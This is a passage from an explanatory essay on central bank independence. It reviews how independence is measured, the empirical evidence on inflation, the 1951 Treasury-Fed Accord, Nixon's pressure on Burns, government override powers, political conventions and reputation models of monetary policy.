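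The scores record some changes that hardly matter. In 2002 Australia moved the power to appoint the central bank's governor from the governor-general to the treasurer, and Baumann's team mention this as a reform that lowered the country's score. But the governor-general makes such appointments on ministers' advice, so the government was already making the decision.

Coders also disagree about what the statutes mean. In 1998 the economist Gabriel Mangano compared Cukierman's index with an earlier one by Vittorio Grilli, Donato Masciandaro and Guido Tabellini on the nine criteria and 17 countries they shared. He found non-negligible problems of interpretation in nearly a third of the values. The two indices disagreed in almost 60 per cent of the countries on whether the central bank may buy government debt directly from the government.

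Cukierman and his co-authors also counted how often each country changed its governor, because a president could demand a resignation after one year even if the statute promised eight. If a country changes its governor more than about once every four or five years, its governors probably come and go with governments. Argentina changed its governor almost once a year on average between 1950 and 1989. Low turnover does not always mean independence, because a governor who always obeys may stay for decades. Researchers therefore now often separate departures at the end of a term from irregular ones, as Jung and colleagues do in their robustness checks.

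### Inflation, from sixteen countries to a hundred and fifty-five

The best-known result comes from Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers (1993), who compared average inflation between 1955 and 1988 with legal independence in sixteen rich countries. They found what SUERF's *Central bank independence and inflation* (2023) calls a near-perfect negative correlation. Germany and Switzerland, with the most independent banks, had inflation of about 3 per cent a year, while New Zealand and Spain, near the bottom of the scale, had between 7 and 9. Countries with independent banks had no worse growth or unemployment. Governments had this evidence during the reforms of the 1990s, and to many of them independence seemed to lower inflation without harming growth or employment.

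In the wider sample that Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti collected, greater legal independence went with lower inflation in industrial countries but not in developing ones. In developing countries, inflation was higher where central bank governors were replaced more often. This suggests that practice matters where it departs from the law, though high inflation could equally cause frequent dismissals.

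Marta Campillo and Jeffrey Miron (1997) then compared inflation across some sixty countries, accounting for other possible causes such as openness to trade, public debt and political instability. Central bank independence explained little once these were included. The earlier correlation came from sixteen rich countries, too few to separate one cause from another, so it could easily have reflected other things that Germany and Switzerland had in common.

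Klomp and de Haan (2010), in *Inflation and Central Bank Independence*, pooled 59 studies of independence and inflation. They found that published results were significantly skewed towards those showing an effect, but that a significant effect remained after correcting for this publication bias. The choice of independence index did not explain why the studies' results differed. The working-paper version was more guarded, reporting a negative relation in OECD countries that was sensitive to the index and the period, and omitted-variable bias in the simplest comparisons. Iwasaki and Uegaki (2015), in *Central Bank Independence and Inflation in Transition Economies*, pooled 282 estimates and found the negative relation both in former communist countries and elsewhere. Few of the pooled studies could establish whether independence had caused the lower inflation, and pooling them does not fix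 this.

Acemoglu and colleagues shifted the question from whether reform works to where it works. They followed 52 countries from 1972 to 2005, leaving out Africa and the former communist states. Instead of using detailed scores of central bank independence, they counted each country as reformed from the year of its main central bank reform. They compared each country with its own past and controlled for changes in inflation common to all countries in a given year. To keep hyperinflations from dominating the results, they used inflation divided by one plus inflation. On average, reform lowered this measure by 0.036, with a standard error of 0.034, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

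Acemoglu and colleagues then sorted the countries by a published rating of how tightly institutions constrain the head of government. They expected reform to have little effect where constraints were weak, because rulers could ignore it, or where constraints were strong, because inflation there had rarely been very high. Their example of the second case is Britain, where inflation was already low before the Bank of England became independent. They expected the largest effect in the middle group, and found it there. Among the 40 countries that reformed, their inflation measure fell by 0.097 in that group, which they translate into 24 percentage points of annual inflation for a country at the sample average of 58 per cent.

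A few hyperinflations raised the average inflation rate, while the median was 8 per cent. At the median, the same estimate implies a fall of 11 points, which is more than the inflation rate itself. The estimate is best read as evidence about countries with very high inflation. Acemoglu's team are also more certain that the middle group differs from the strongly constrained group than from the weakly constrained one, and in some of their estimates reform also had a long-run effect in countries with weak institutions.

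Their hump-shaped pattern differs from Keefer and Stasavage's finding that more veto players made the law work better, mostly because the two studies measure different things. Strong checks may make a central bank law more reliable but leave it little inflation to reduce if the same checks had already kept inflation low. Both studies broadly find that a law does least where nobody can restrain the government.

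### The newest estimates disagree

Baumann and colleagues borrowed their method from medical statistics, where researchers must often judge a treatment that patients start and stop as their health changes. Central bank reform poses a similar problem, since high inflation may prompt a reform that then affects inflation. They estimated what inflation would have been in 2010 if all 60 countries in their study had had an independent central bank from 1998 to 2008, and what it would have been if none had. They drew up an explicit map of causes, including past inflation and political stability, to decide what else to allow for. They found no strong support for the view that years of independence necessarily lower inflation.

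An effect of independence would have been hard to detect in this study. It classed a central bank as independent if its score was above 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a reform that raised the score from 0.20 to 0.44 counted as no reform. It measured inflation in a single year. Only about 17 per cent of the countries were rich, and by 1998 many of the worst inflations were over. The study shows that the effect is not large and general enough to appear under these conditions, but it does not settle what happened in the 1980s and early 1990s.

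In a paper the ECB published, Jung and colleagues studied all 155 countries in Romelli's index over half a century. Their main outcome is excess money growth, the amount by which the money supply outgrows real output. To separate cause from effect, they used an instrument, something that changes a country's law but should not otherwise influence its inflation. Their instrument was the legal independence of other central banks in the same region, on the theory that governments copy their neighbours.

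Independence reduced money growth in their results, and the full effect took ten years to appear. They estimate that a rise of one percentage point in the legal score cuts excess money growth by 21 per cent after a decade, which is hard to believe as stated. When they compared countries that had made large reforms with similar countries that had not, the reduction was 2 to 3 per cent, which is the safer figure. Reversals of earlier reforms raised money growth. The benefit of independence was significant in democracies but not in autocracies, was larger where public debt exceeded 90 per cent of national income, and came mainly from the years before 2000.

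They acknowledge in their survey of earlier work that the link between money growth and inflation has loosened in recent decades, especially in advanced economies, which weakens the money measure. Their second outcome, credibility, is the gap between actual inflation and the bank's target. It looks backwards and applies the latest target to every year, so it comes close to measuring inflation itself.

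### Cause or company

At least some of the causation may run from inflation to the law. Between 1990 and 2003, according to research that Baumann and colleagues summarise, independence increased most in countries that had started with low independence and high inflation. A country that reforms when inflation is at its peak will usually see it fall afterwards whatever its central bank does. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore checked whether inflation was already falling five years before reform. They found no such trend in the middle group. In the weakly constrained countries inflation had, if anything, been rising, which is consistent with governments there reforming in the middle of a crisis.

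Central bank reforms also come together with other policies. Argentina tied its currency to the dollar shortly before it made its central bank independent, and inflation in Bolivia and Chile began falling before their reforms. Acemoglu's team therefore treat their estimates as the effect of a whole anti-inflation programme, of which the central bank law is one part. If an IMF lending programme requires a balanced budget, a new exchange rate regime and an independent central bank in the same year, researchers can't separate their effects by timing alone.

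Other causes could produce both a strong law and low inflation. A society with reliable courts may protect its central bank as it protects contracts, and voters who have lived through a long inflation may demand both stable prices and an institution to maintain them. The economist Adam Posen emphasized the role of banks and other financial firms that oppose inflation. Comparing each country with its own past controls for influences that stay constant, such as a long legal tradition, but not for a change in public mood that coincides with the reform.

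The remaining alternative explanation is that inflation fell almost everywhere in the 1990s, when most of the reforms took place. Critics point to globalisation and the Great Moderation, the calmer economic conditions after the mid-1980s. Cyprus Mail's *ECB warns central bank independence key to price stability* (2026) reports that ECB researchers compared conditions before and after reforms in 155 countries, controlling for a wide range of economic and institutional factors. Countries reformed in different years, which helps separate the effect of the law from the global trend.

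Jung and colleagues use neighbours' laws as an instrument, which helps less if the timing of reform was regional. In Latin America, many governments made their central banks independent within a few years of one another, and several were cutting deficits and fixing exchange rates in the same period. The neighbours' laws may therefore partly reflect a regional turn against inflation, which could have lowered inflation by other routes. The model allows for differences between countries and for worldwide changes from year to year, but the reported equation has no term for changes specific to one region. The estimated effect is also concentrated before 2000, perhaps because the laws worked when there was a lot of inflation to remove, or perhaps because reform and disinflation merely coincided.

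### The sceptics' case

The strongest dissent questions what the indices measure, as well as causation. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, argues in *The Myth of Central Bank Independence* that legal independence has little power to predict price stability. Its main example is Japan, which had stable prices before 1998 even though the Bank of Japan had one of the least independent statutes in the world. The Center judges that the bank was far more independent in practice than in law, and that the Federal Reserve is less independent than its high legal score suggests. In the Center's view, researchers who tried to repair the scores by adding information about how banks behave mixed law and practice together. It attributes price stability largely to the priority that a society gives it, and thinks researchers should stop trying to measure independence.

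Japan shows that a country can have stable prices without an independent statute, which is consistent with the correlation. Berger, de Haan and Eijffinger reviewed the objections to the early findings in *Central Bank Independence: An Update of Theory and Evidence* and concluded that the negative relationship with inflation was "quite robust". The complaint about measurement is more serious, because errors could bias the result either way. Random mistakes in reading statutes would make a real relationship look weaker than it is. But if coders know that Germany has low inflation when they interpret its law, their scores will make the relationship look stronger. Acemoglu's reform dates are a good remedy because dating a statute does not require judging the bank's conduct. With this cleaner measure, the average effect shrank to statistical insignificance, as the Center would expect, but the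 effect in the middle group remained.

### What a statute does by itself

In 1995 Zimbabwe gave its central bank more autonomy, including control of its own budget, and made controlling inflation its only objective. Hyperinflation followed under Robert Mugabe's government, which Acemoglu and colleagues attribute to his need to pay the military and other supporters after he had run out of other resources. They doubt that time inconsistency has much to do with such cases. A government that prints money to stay in power is far more tempted to do so than one hoping for slightly higher employment, and the consequences of breaking a statute are small by comparison.

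Colombia's law restrained its government, and inflation fell after the central bank became independent in 1991. President Ernesto Samper, who took office in 1994 and was soon fighting off impeachment over drug money in his campaign, could not get cheap credit from the bank as earlier presidents had. Commentators at the time thought he bought support with public spending instead, including large pay rises for teachers. Acemoglu and his colleagues call this a seesaw effect and find some evidence of it in other countries with moderate constraints on political power, though it is less robust than their result on inflation.

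Jung and colleagues find a ten-year delay, yet a statute's procedural obstacles to repeal are as high on its first day as they will ever be. If the effect builds up over a decade, some of it probably comes from things that take time to develop, such as officials' habits and the public's experience of the bank. Slow wage and debt contracts could explain part of the delay, but hardly all ten years.

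Britain and New Zealand are the hardest cases for the view that legislative obstacles are what protect central bank independence. Keefer and Stasavage would expect the law to matter least where a single majority can repeal it, yet New Zealand's parliament left interest rates with the central bank each time it rewrote the bank's governing Act.

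## Conventions that restrain governments beyond the statute

Most of what stops ministers in Britain and New Zealand from taking back control of interest rates must lie outside statute. Ministers are restrained partly by unwritten rules that politicians follow about how to treat a central bank. Lawyers in Britain and the Commonwealth call such rules conventions.

### A rule that no court enforces

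Adrian Vermeule, a Harvard law professor, applied the idea of conventions to American agencies. His *Conventions of Agency Independence* (2013) defines a convention as a regular pattern of political behaviour that people follow from a sense of obligation. The President's annual pardon of a Thanksgiving turkey is only a habit, because nobody thinks he has to do it and nobody would punish him for stopping. Courts enforce laws but not conventions, so politicians who breach a convention answer to voters, other politicians or their own conscience. Commonwealth judges may take a convention into account when they interpret a statute, but they will not order anyone to obey it.

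Vermeule distinguishes between thin and thick senses of obligation. Officials with a thin sense comply because they expect a breach to do them more harm than good, while those with a thick sense believe a breach would be wrong or never consider one. He admits that outsiders can seldom tell the two apart without private evidence such as a diary, because both produce the same behaviour.

The earlier example can illustrate the thin version. Suppose two parties alternate in office and each leaves the bank alone as long as the other does. A government that overrides a trusted bank gains 1.33 at once. After that neither party holds back, the public expects inflation of 2, and the loss is 6 instead of 4 in every later year. If the government weights each year at a fraction w of the year before, the extra losses add up to 2w/(1 − w), which exceeds 1.33 once w is above 0.4. Before an election, when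 the government wants output 6 per cent above normal, the immediate gain is 3 and w has to be above 0.6 to deter a breach. This overstates the deterrent, because it assumes that everyone notices the breach and that nobody ever restores the old rule.

### Why Presidents have not fired the Fed chair

Vermeule's leading example is the chair of the Federal Reserve. The Federal Reserve Act protects the seven governors from removal except "for cause", but it sets a four-year term for the chair without mentioning removal from that post. The Supreme Court held in 1897 that a fixed term alone does not stop a President from dismissing an official, and in 1903 that only very clear wording would. On that reading, a President could demote the chair to ordinary governor over an interest rate decision. Congress left the point unsettled in 1935. A House committee wanted the chair to serve "until the further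 order of the President" and the bankers' association wanted explicit protection, but neither proposal reached the final Act.

No President had formally removed a chair when Vermeule wrote, and he called it "unimaginable" that one would do so over economic policy, a judgement that events since 2025 have tested. He thought the Senate was the main deterrent. Congress usually has to pass something to punish a President who oversteps, and it rarely manages to. But a President who removes the chair needs the Senate's consent to a successor, so senators can punish him by withholding it. This argument became somewhat weaker a few months after he published it, when the Senate lowered the vote needed to end debate on most nominations from sixty to a simple majority, so a President whose party controls the Senate now has less to fear.

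Vermeule's opposite case is the National Labor Relations Board, which rules on disputes between unions and employers. Its members are explicitly protected against dismissal, yet their votes predictably favor one side or the other depending on which party appointed them. Vermeule concludes that protection in the statute is neither necessary nor sufficient for independence. He also cites disputed reports that President Reagan's aides used informal pressure to ease Paul Volcker out as Federal Reserve chair in 1987. He treats these as evidence of a convention protecting the chair, since people who break a rule quietly seem to accept that it exists. This evidence is weaker, because a White House that only wanted to avoid alarming bond investors would have been just as discreet.

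### How the Fed stopped holding down the Treasury's borrowing costs

The convention that Presidents leave interest rates to the Fed is younger than the Fed. In April 1942, at the Treasury's request, the Fed committed to holding the rate on short-term Treasury bills at 3/8 per cent, and it kept the yield on long-term government bonds from rising above 2.5 per cent, as Romero recounts in *The Treasury-Fed Accord*. A bond's yield rises when its price falls, so the Fed had to buy whatever bonds other investors would not hold at the chosen price. It paid with newly created money and so lost control of the money supply. Consumer prices rose 17.6 per cent in the year to June 1947 and 9.5 per cent in the year after. President Truman and his Treasury Secretary, John Snyder, still wanted to keep the ceiling on bond yields, partly to protect citizens who had bought war bonds.

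At first the Fed did not believe it could refuse to hold interest rates down. Hetzel and Leach's *The Fiftieth Anniversary of the Treasury-Fed Accord* quotes a 1947 letter in which the Board predicted that if it let rates rise, the Treasury would go to the President, the President would go to Congress, and the Fed's freedom of action "would in all probability be promptly terminated".

In August 1950, two months after the Korean War began, the Federal Open Market Committee, the governors and regional presidents who set Fed policy, raised the one-year rate from 1.25 to 1.375 per cent without Snyder's agreement. He responded by announcing new notes at 1.25 per cent. Leach, who had just joined the Board's staff as head of its government securities section, suggested a way to raise market rates despite this. The Fed bought the new notes itself so that the sale would not fail, and sold its other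 short-term securities at lower prices, which pushed those rates up. It did not change the 2.5 per cent ceiling.

The ceiling became the issue that winter, after China entered the war. Between December and February consumer prices rose at an annual rate of 21 per cent. On 18 January 1951 Snyder said in a speech that the Fed's chair, Thomas McCabe, had agreed to keep financing the government within the 2.5 per cent rate. McCabe told his colleagues he had made no such agreement. On 31 January Truman summoned the entire committee to the White House, which no President had done before. The members made no promise, but the next morning the White House announced that they had pledged to keep government securities stable for as long as the emergency lasted. Marriner Eccles, whom Truman had replaced as chair in 1948 but who was still a governor, then gave the newspapers the committee's own record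 of the meeting without consulting his colleagues, and it made headlines on Sunday 4 February.

Three senators urged the Fed to withdraw a letter it had sent Truman defending its position, and the large banks declined to support it. The committee refused to back down and told the Treasury that from 19 February it would no longer maintain the existing arrangement. The Treasury had debt to refinance and could not risk an open quarrel. While Snyder was in hospital for a cataract operation, his assistant secretary, William McChesney Martin, negotiated a settlement with the Fed's staff.

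The Accord that the Treasury and the Fed announced on 4 March 1951 is one sentence long and mentions no interest rate. Its detailed terms were temporary. The Treasury would offer holders of its 2.5 per cent bonds a new bond that paid 2.75 per cent but could not be resold on the market. The Fed would keep its lending rate to banks at 1.75 per cent until the end of the year and spend up to $200 million supporting the price of the five-year notes into which holders could convert the new bonds. It spent the whole sum in three days and turned down the Treasury's request for more. *What is the Treasury-Fed Accord of 1951, and why is it important?*, published by Brookings, dates the complete break to 1953. Truman asked McCabe to resign as Fed chairman and appointed Martin, and many on Wall Street concluded that the Treasury had recaptured the Fed. Martin instead defended its independence, and Truman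 called him a traitor when they met by chance on a New York street years later.

Brookings reports that Edward Nelson, Gary Richardson and David Wilcox date the Fed's independence from the Banking Act of 1935 rather than from 1951, and stress that the Fed could lawfully have refused the Treasury during the war. They worry that a President might claim the power to cancel an agreement between two agencies, whereas only Congress or the courts could undo an Act. They are right about the law, but the 1935 Act was in force throughout the years when the Fed held the Treasury's rates down. Anna Kovner, research director at the Richmond Fed, writes in *Resisting the Siren Song of Easy Money* (Kovner 2026) that legal independence also had to be exercised in practice, and that this took decades to develop.

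### Nixon, Burns and the price level

Richard Nixon believed that tight money had lost him the 1960 presidential election. When he swore in Arthur Burns, a friend and former adviser, as Fed chair in 1970, he joked that he hoped Burns would independently conclude "that my views are the ones that should be followed". In February 1972, as the next election approached, Nixon told an adviser in a conversation he secretly taped that war would be declared if Burns did not "come around some". Burns wrote in his diary that the President would do anything to be re-elected, and also that he had assured Nixon the money supply would not decline.

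*Political Pressure on the Fed* (Drechsel 2026) presents further evidence that Burns gave way. By an established estimate, policy in the last quarter of 1971 was more than 1.5 percentage points easier than economic conditions warranted. Between Burns's appointment and the election, committee members cast 22 dissenting votes, 20 of them for tighter policy. From the election until Nixon resigned, they cast 17, 12 of them for easier policy. Drechsel concedes that the diary contains no "smoking gun". Robert Hetzel, the Richmond Fed economist who co-wrote the history of the Accord, took a different view in 1998, arguing that Burns blamed inflation on forces such as union power and did not think monetary policy was its root cause.

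To measure what such pressure does to prices, Drechsel recorded more than 800 meetings, calls and other contacts with Fed officials from Presidents' daily schedules between 1933 and 2016. Nixon had 160 and Clinton 6. Contacts alone do not show pressure, since a President may simply want advice in a recession. Drechsel therefore used a statistical model that predicts contacts, interest rates, prices and other quarterly series from their past values. From the changes the model did not predict, he isolated a "political pressure shock" by requiring it to raise contacts, lower interest rates, raise prices, and be the main cause of the jump in contacts in late 1971.

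A shock of ten extra contacts in one quarter lowers interest rates by a percentage point at once and leaves prices about 4 per cent higher after several years. Nixon met Burns 17 times in each of the last two quarters of 1971. Drechsel estimates that half that rate for six months, or 17 contacts in total, raises the price level by about 7 per cent over a decade, or roughly 0.7 points of inflation a year. An earlier version of the paper, *Estimating the Effects of Political Pressure on the Fed*, gave more than 8 per cent. He finds little sign that output rose and no effect on unemployment, so on these estimates the pressure did not produce the boom it was meant to.

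Drechsel assumes that pressure raises prices at first, which partly builds in the direction of the effect, so his main findings are its size and persistence. He also relies heavily on one episode in 1971, the year the United States stopped exchanging dollars for gold. He responds with two checks. A general "1971 inflationary shock", estimated without the contacts data, raises prices only briefly, and adding Lyndon Johnson's pressure on the Fed in the 1960s leaves his results similar. A more serious limit is that counting meetings misses pressure applied in other ways. Fed chairs' calendars show only nine contacts with Donald Trump in his first term, although he repeatedly attacked the Fed's rate increases in public.

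By then Trump was breaking the White House's practice of about 25 years of not commenting on interest rates. George H. W. Bush's administration had openly pressed for lower rates in the early 1990s, but from 1993 Robert Rubin, Clinton's chief economic adviser and later his Treasury Secretary, persuaded the White House to stay silent. He reasoned that public pressure would not move the Fed and could make bond investors worry about inflation. George W. Bush and Barack Obama largely kept to the practice, and both also had few contacts with the Fed. The practice was stricter than the rule Nixon had broken, since it barred even remarks to reporters.

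Investors seem to take a President's remarks more seriously when he can back them with appointments. *Jawboning the Fed* (2026) found that political pressure on the Fed moves the interest rates that markets expect. The effect is strongest at the shortest horizons, still detectable for rates three months ahead, and absent beyond that. It more than doubles when the President's party holds a majority on the Board. Bad economic news could prompt both presidential complaints and expectations of a rate cut, but it would not by itself explain this difference, since the same news would justify the same cut whichever party held the majority.

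### Override powers that ministers have never used

The public learned the full extent of Nixon's pressure on Burns only when the tapes and Burns's diary became public. Four other countries gave their governments a legal, public way to overrule the central bank.

| Law | What the government may do | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Canada: Bank of Canada Act, section 14 | The finance minister may give the Governor a written directive on monetary policy, which the Bank must follow | Consultation with the Governor and cabinet approval; specific terms and a stated period; publication and notice to Parliament |
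| United Kingdom: Bank of England Act 1998, section 19 | The Treasury may direct the Bank on monetary policy by order | Consultation with the Governor; public interest and "extreme economic circumstances"; lapses after 28 days unless both Houses approve, and after three months in any case |
| Australia: Reserve Bank Act 1959, section 11 | The government may determine the bank's policy by order | An attempt to agree first; the government accepts responsibility; Parliament receives the order, the government's reasons and the bank's own statement |
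| New Zealand: Reserve Bank Act 1989, section 12 | The government could replace price stability with another economic objective by order | A published order, for up to twelve months at a time |

No government has used any of them. New Zealand's governments took the easier course of agreeing a looser inflation target with the Governor in 1996 and 2002.

Canada's clause came out of a failed attempt to dismiss the Governor of the Bank of Canada. In 1961 John Diefenbaker's government tried to remove James Coyne, who had kept money tight while unemployment was high. Ministers had earlier told Parliament that monetary policy was the Bank's responsibility, so it was unclear who had the final say. Coyne refused to resign, and the House of Commons passed a bill declaring his post vacant. The Senate, where the opposition had a majority, rejected it. Coyne, having made his point, then resigned. His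 successor, Louis Rasminsky, accepted the job on the published understanding that the government could overrule the Bank if it did so openly, and Parliament wrote this into law in 1967.

In Australia, a government-commissioned review recommended in 2023 that section 11 be abolished, and the government's reform bill initially included the repeal. Former treasurers, including Peter Costello, objected that elected ministers should keep final responsibility. In September 2024 the Greens offered to support the bill if the Treasurer, Jim Chalmers, used section 11 to force a rate cut. He refused. The Act that Parliament passed in November kept an override power.

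A minister can deny having pressed the governor by telephone, but one who issues a directive has to sign it, defend it in Parliament and probably find a new governor, since Rasminsky made clear that a governor who could not in good conscience carry one out should resign. The written clause also lets a governor respond to private pressure by saying that the minister is free to put the request in writing. The United States has no such clause, so a President who wants lower rates has to rely on persuasion and appointments. Even with one, Nixon probably would not have chosen a published order in an election year. In Lohmann's model, the bank gives way just before the minister would act, which is also a possible, less flattering explanation for why no directive has been issued.

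### How conventions begin and end

Vermeule borrows an example from the social theorist Jon Elster, in which people at a conference sit more or less anywhere on the first day, return to the same seats on the second, and feel entitled to them by the third. The years after the Accord were calm enough for a similar convention to form. Inflation fell below 1.5 per cent in 1952, and President Eisenhower, who took office the next year, shared the Fed's aim of stable prices. Hetzel and Leach think these conditions gave the Fed's fragile independence time to develop.

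A failed attack on a convention can also strengthen it. In 1983 Reagan dismissed three members of the Commission on Civil Rights, who had no legal protection against dismissal. He could not get his replacements confirmed, and Congress ended the dispute by adding that protection to the statute.

Conventions have usually ended when one person broke them and got away with it. Thomas Jefferson addressed Congress only in writing, and his successors did the same for more than a century, until Woodrow Wilson spoke in person. The two-term limit for Presidents ended in 1940, when Franklin Roosevelt won a third term with war under way in Europe. The country restored that limit by constitutional amendment, but no President went back to Jefferson's rule. An emergency helps because the person breaking the rule can call the breach an exception. Truman tried this in 1951, when he told the Federal Open Market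 Committee that the country faced the greatest emergency in its history, but it did not work.

In *The Myth of Independence* (2017), the political scientist Sarah Binder and the investment manager Mark Spindel argue that the Fed depends on Congress, which leaves it alone in good times and blames and reforms it in bad ones, so the Fed has to keep enough legislators on its side. They would explain Truman's failure in 1951 this way, without any convention. Binder and Hetzel both said in Marketplace's *How a divorce between the Treasury and Fed helped build the modern economy* (2022) that after the newspapers printed the Fed's account, Treasury officials realised Congress would not support Truman. Eccles had told his colleagues that if Congress disliked what they were doing, it could change the rules.

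Congress was less clearly behind the Fed than this suggests, since three senators urged the Fed to retreat. Truman's political collapse, which Hetzel and Leach also cite, came mostly after he dismissed General MacArthur on 10 April, five weeks after the Accord. His collapse helps explain why he never reopened the fight, but not why the Treasury settled. The Fed probably needed Congress only to do nothing in 1951.

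Binder and Spindel's account fits 1971 better. Burns warned the committee that December that people were asking whether the Fed meant to nullify what the administration, "with the support of Congress", was trying to achieve. Since both branches wanted faster growth, nobody in Washington was likely to punish Nixon for pressuring the Fed. Their account has more difficulty with 1994. The Fed raised its main rate from 3 to 5.5 per cent between February and November, the month in which the Democrats lost control of both chambers. Clinton had strong partisan reasons to complain, his party controlled Congress during the rate rises, and no law prevented him from complaining, but he largely kept to Rubin's rule.

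## Reputation and how markets price it

If Robert Rubin was right that presidential complaints about the Fed unsettle bond investors, a government that attacks its central bank risks losing its reputation for keeping inflation low. Lenders, unions and firms may stop expecting low inflation once they see the government go back on its word.

### What a broken promise costs later

Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, worked out when fear of this loss is enough to make a government keep its promise. In the earlier example, a government that broke a believed promise of zero inflation cut its loss from 4 to 2.67, but its loss was 6 once nobody believed its promises. If the same situation repeats every year, breaking the promise lowers the government's loss by 1.33 once and raises it by 2 in each later year of distrust.

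Whether that deters the government depends on w, the weight it gives next year relative to this one. If the public never trusts the government again, the calculation is the same as for the two alternating parties in the example on conventions, and the promise holds if w is at least 0.4. Barro and Gordon assume instead that the public withdraws its trust for only one year. Cheating then loses the government 2w, and the promise holds only if w is at least 0.67.

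Most governments would seem to pass either test easily if they were sure of staying in office. One that discounts the future at 5 per cent a year has a w of 0.95. Ministers who expect to leave office care less about what follows. If they have a 60 per cent chance of still being in power next year, and do not mind what happens to their successors, w falls to 0.57. Fear of permanent distrust would still restrain them, but fear of one bad year would not. A government that wants output 6 per cent above normal before an election gains 3 from cheating and loses at most 2 from a single year of distrust, so on those terms it would cheat even if it were perfectly patient.

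A government that is too impatient to keep a promise of zero inflation may still keep a looser one. In the example, with w at 0.5 and one year of distrust, the lowest inflation rate it can credibly promise is about 0.3 per cent. Allowing a little inflation sharply reduces the gain from cheating but hardly changes the loss from distrust. In Barro and Gordon's own model, the government gains more from surprises, so a promise of zero inflation is never quite believable with only one year of distrust. A government with a w of 0.5 ends up with a third of the full inflation bias, and one with a w of 0.95 with less than 3 per cent.

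Barro and Gordon admit that their theory does not explain why the public would withhold trust for one year rather than five, though the length changes the outcome. In their basic model the harshest punishment, permanent distrust, is always best, because the threat works and nobody ever has to carry it out. But if oil prices or bad harvests also move inflation and the public cannot tell the cause, people will sometimes punish an honest government, and permanent distrust does too much harm. The promise also fails if everyone knows when the game will end. The government has no reason to protect its reputation in the last year, so it inflates. The public foresees this, so the government has no reason to protect its reputation in the year before either, and so on back to the start.

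Barro and Gordon also show that a government can build up trust for later use. If surprise inflation would bring little benefit this year, the government benefits from delivering less inflation than people expected, even if that causes a recession, because people will then expect low inflation when a war or crisis makes a surprise much more valuable.

### Inferring what kind of policymaker it is

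In that model the public knows what the government wants. Backus and Driffill dropped this assumption in *Inflation and Reputation* (1984), which the American Economic Review published the following year. They borrowed from game theorists' work on how a firm gains a reputation for being tough on competitors. In their model, people do not know whether the policymaker is truly strict or would inflate given the chance, so they revise their opinion as they watch what the policymaker does.

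*Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy with Incomplete Information* (Barro 1986) analyzes a version with two types of policymaker. One has committed himself to zero inflation. The other has not, but he gains from being mistaken for the first, so he imitates him for a while. Each year of zero inflation makes the public only somewhat more confident that the policymaker is the committed type, because people know the other type might have done the same.

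In Barro's model, with a discount rate of 10 per cent, the public enters the last three years of a term thinking there is a 17 per cent chance that the policymaker is strict. An uncommitted policymaker delivers zero inflation in the first of those years with a probability of 46 per cent. If he does, the public's estimate rises to 30 per cent, and he imitates the strict type again in the second year with a probability of 35 per cent. If inflation is zero again, the estimate reaches 55 per cent, but in the final year he has no reason to pretend and inflates for certain. Early in a long term, even a very small chance that he is strict is enough to make him keep inflation at zero. If the public begins with an estimate of 5 per cent, he imitates the strict type until about the last five years.

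This solves the problem of the known end date, since the reputation survives until close to the end. It also makes a good record weaker evidence of commitment than it looks. An uncommitted but patient policymaker can keep inflation low for many years, just as a committed one would, and outsiders can tell the two apart only when the uncommitted one lets inflation rise.

A strict policymaker can cause a recession if the public doubts that he is strict. Suppose that in the running example people think the two types equally likely and expect the uncommitted one to choose whatever inflation suits him that year. They then expect inflation of 0.8 per cent, and when the strict policymaker keeps it at zero, output falls 0.8 per cent below normal. If they think there is only a 20 per cent chance that he is strict, they expect 1.45 per cent and the recession is nearly twice as deep. Backus and Driffill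 concluded that an attempt to bring inflation down may cause a recession even if prices are perfectly free to adjust.

### Volcker buys a reputation

When Paul Volcker became chair of the Federal Reserve in August 1979, American consumer price inflation was almost 12 per cent and unemployment was about 6 per cent. In October the Fed announced that it would control the growth of bank reserves and let interest rates move freely. The federal funds rate, the Fed's main policy rate, averaged 11 per cent in August and more than 17 per cent the following April. Then a recession began and the Fed let the rate drop to 9 per cent by July 1980, although inflation was still about 13 per cent. By January 1981 the rate was back at 19 per cent, and this time the Fed kept it high through most of a second, much longer recession. By the end of 1982 inflation had fallen below 4 per cent, from a peak of nearly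 15 per cent in March 1980, and unemployment had reached 10.8 per cent, the highest since the 1930s.

Investors took much longer to believe that the Fed would keep inflation low. In June 1984, with inflation at about 4 per cent, the government still paid more than 13 per cent to borrow for ten years. Large budget deficits explain some of that gap, but lenders who trusted the Fed to hold inflation at 4 per cent would hardly have needed a margin of 9 points. In 1980, professional forecasters expected inflation of roughly 8 per cent a year over the next decade, and when the decade ended they still expected about 4 per cent.

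The two-type model fits this history fairly well. After the 1970s people had good reason to think the Fed would back down from fighting inflation, and in the summer of 1980 it seemed to. Only a recession that an uncommitted policymaker would have cut short could change their minds. The same facts fit a simpler explanation, in which people expect roughly the inflation they have recently experienced, regardless of whether they think the Fed is committed. Both explanations predict slow learning and a painful disinflation, so we can't tell from the Volcker years which is right. A better test is an event that should change people's expectations before it changes any prices, and that requires a daily measure of expectations.

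### How to measure what people believe

The direct way to measure expected inflation is to ask people. The University of Michigan surveys American households every month about inflation over the next year and over the next five to ten years, and the Philadelphia Fed polls professional forecasters every quarter. But respondents lose nothing by being wrong, and households often answer in round numbers with recent petrol prices in mind.

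Bond prices reflect the inflation expectations of people with their own money at stake. An ordinary government bond pays fixed sums, while the payments on an inflation-linked bond rise with a price index. If a ten-year ordinary bond yields 4.5 per cent and a linked one yields 2.2 per cent, the ordinary bond is the better purchase only if inflation averages less than about 2.3 per cent. Economists call the gap between the two yields breakeven inflation. It is an imperfect measure of expected inflation, because investors may pay extra for protection against inflation, which widens the gap, and linked bonds are often harder to sell, which narrows it. Britain has issued linked bonds since 1981, and the United States since 1997.

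Prices that depend on the distant future reveal the most about a central bank's reputation. If investors trust the bank, a surprising jobs report may change the inflation they expect next year, but it should not change what they expect ten years from now. Gürkaynak, Levin and Swanson, in *Does Inflation Targeting Anchor Long-Run Inflation Expectations?*, found that American long-term interest rates moved a great deal in response to economic news at a time when the Fed had no published inflation target. Rates in Britain and Sweden, which had targets, generally did not. But British rates had behaved much like American ones until the Bank of England became independent in 1997, even though Britain had adopted its target in 1992. This gives some reason to think that a target set and pursued by politicians did not reassure investors much by itself, though it is the experience of one country.

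### What investors made of the Bank of England's independence

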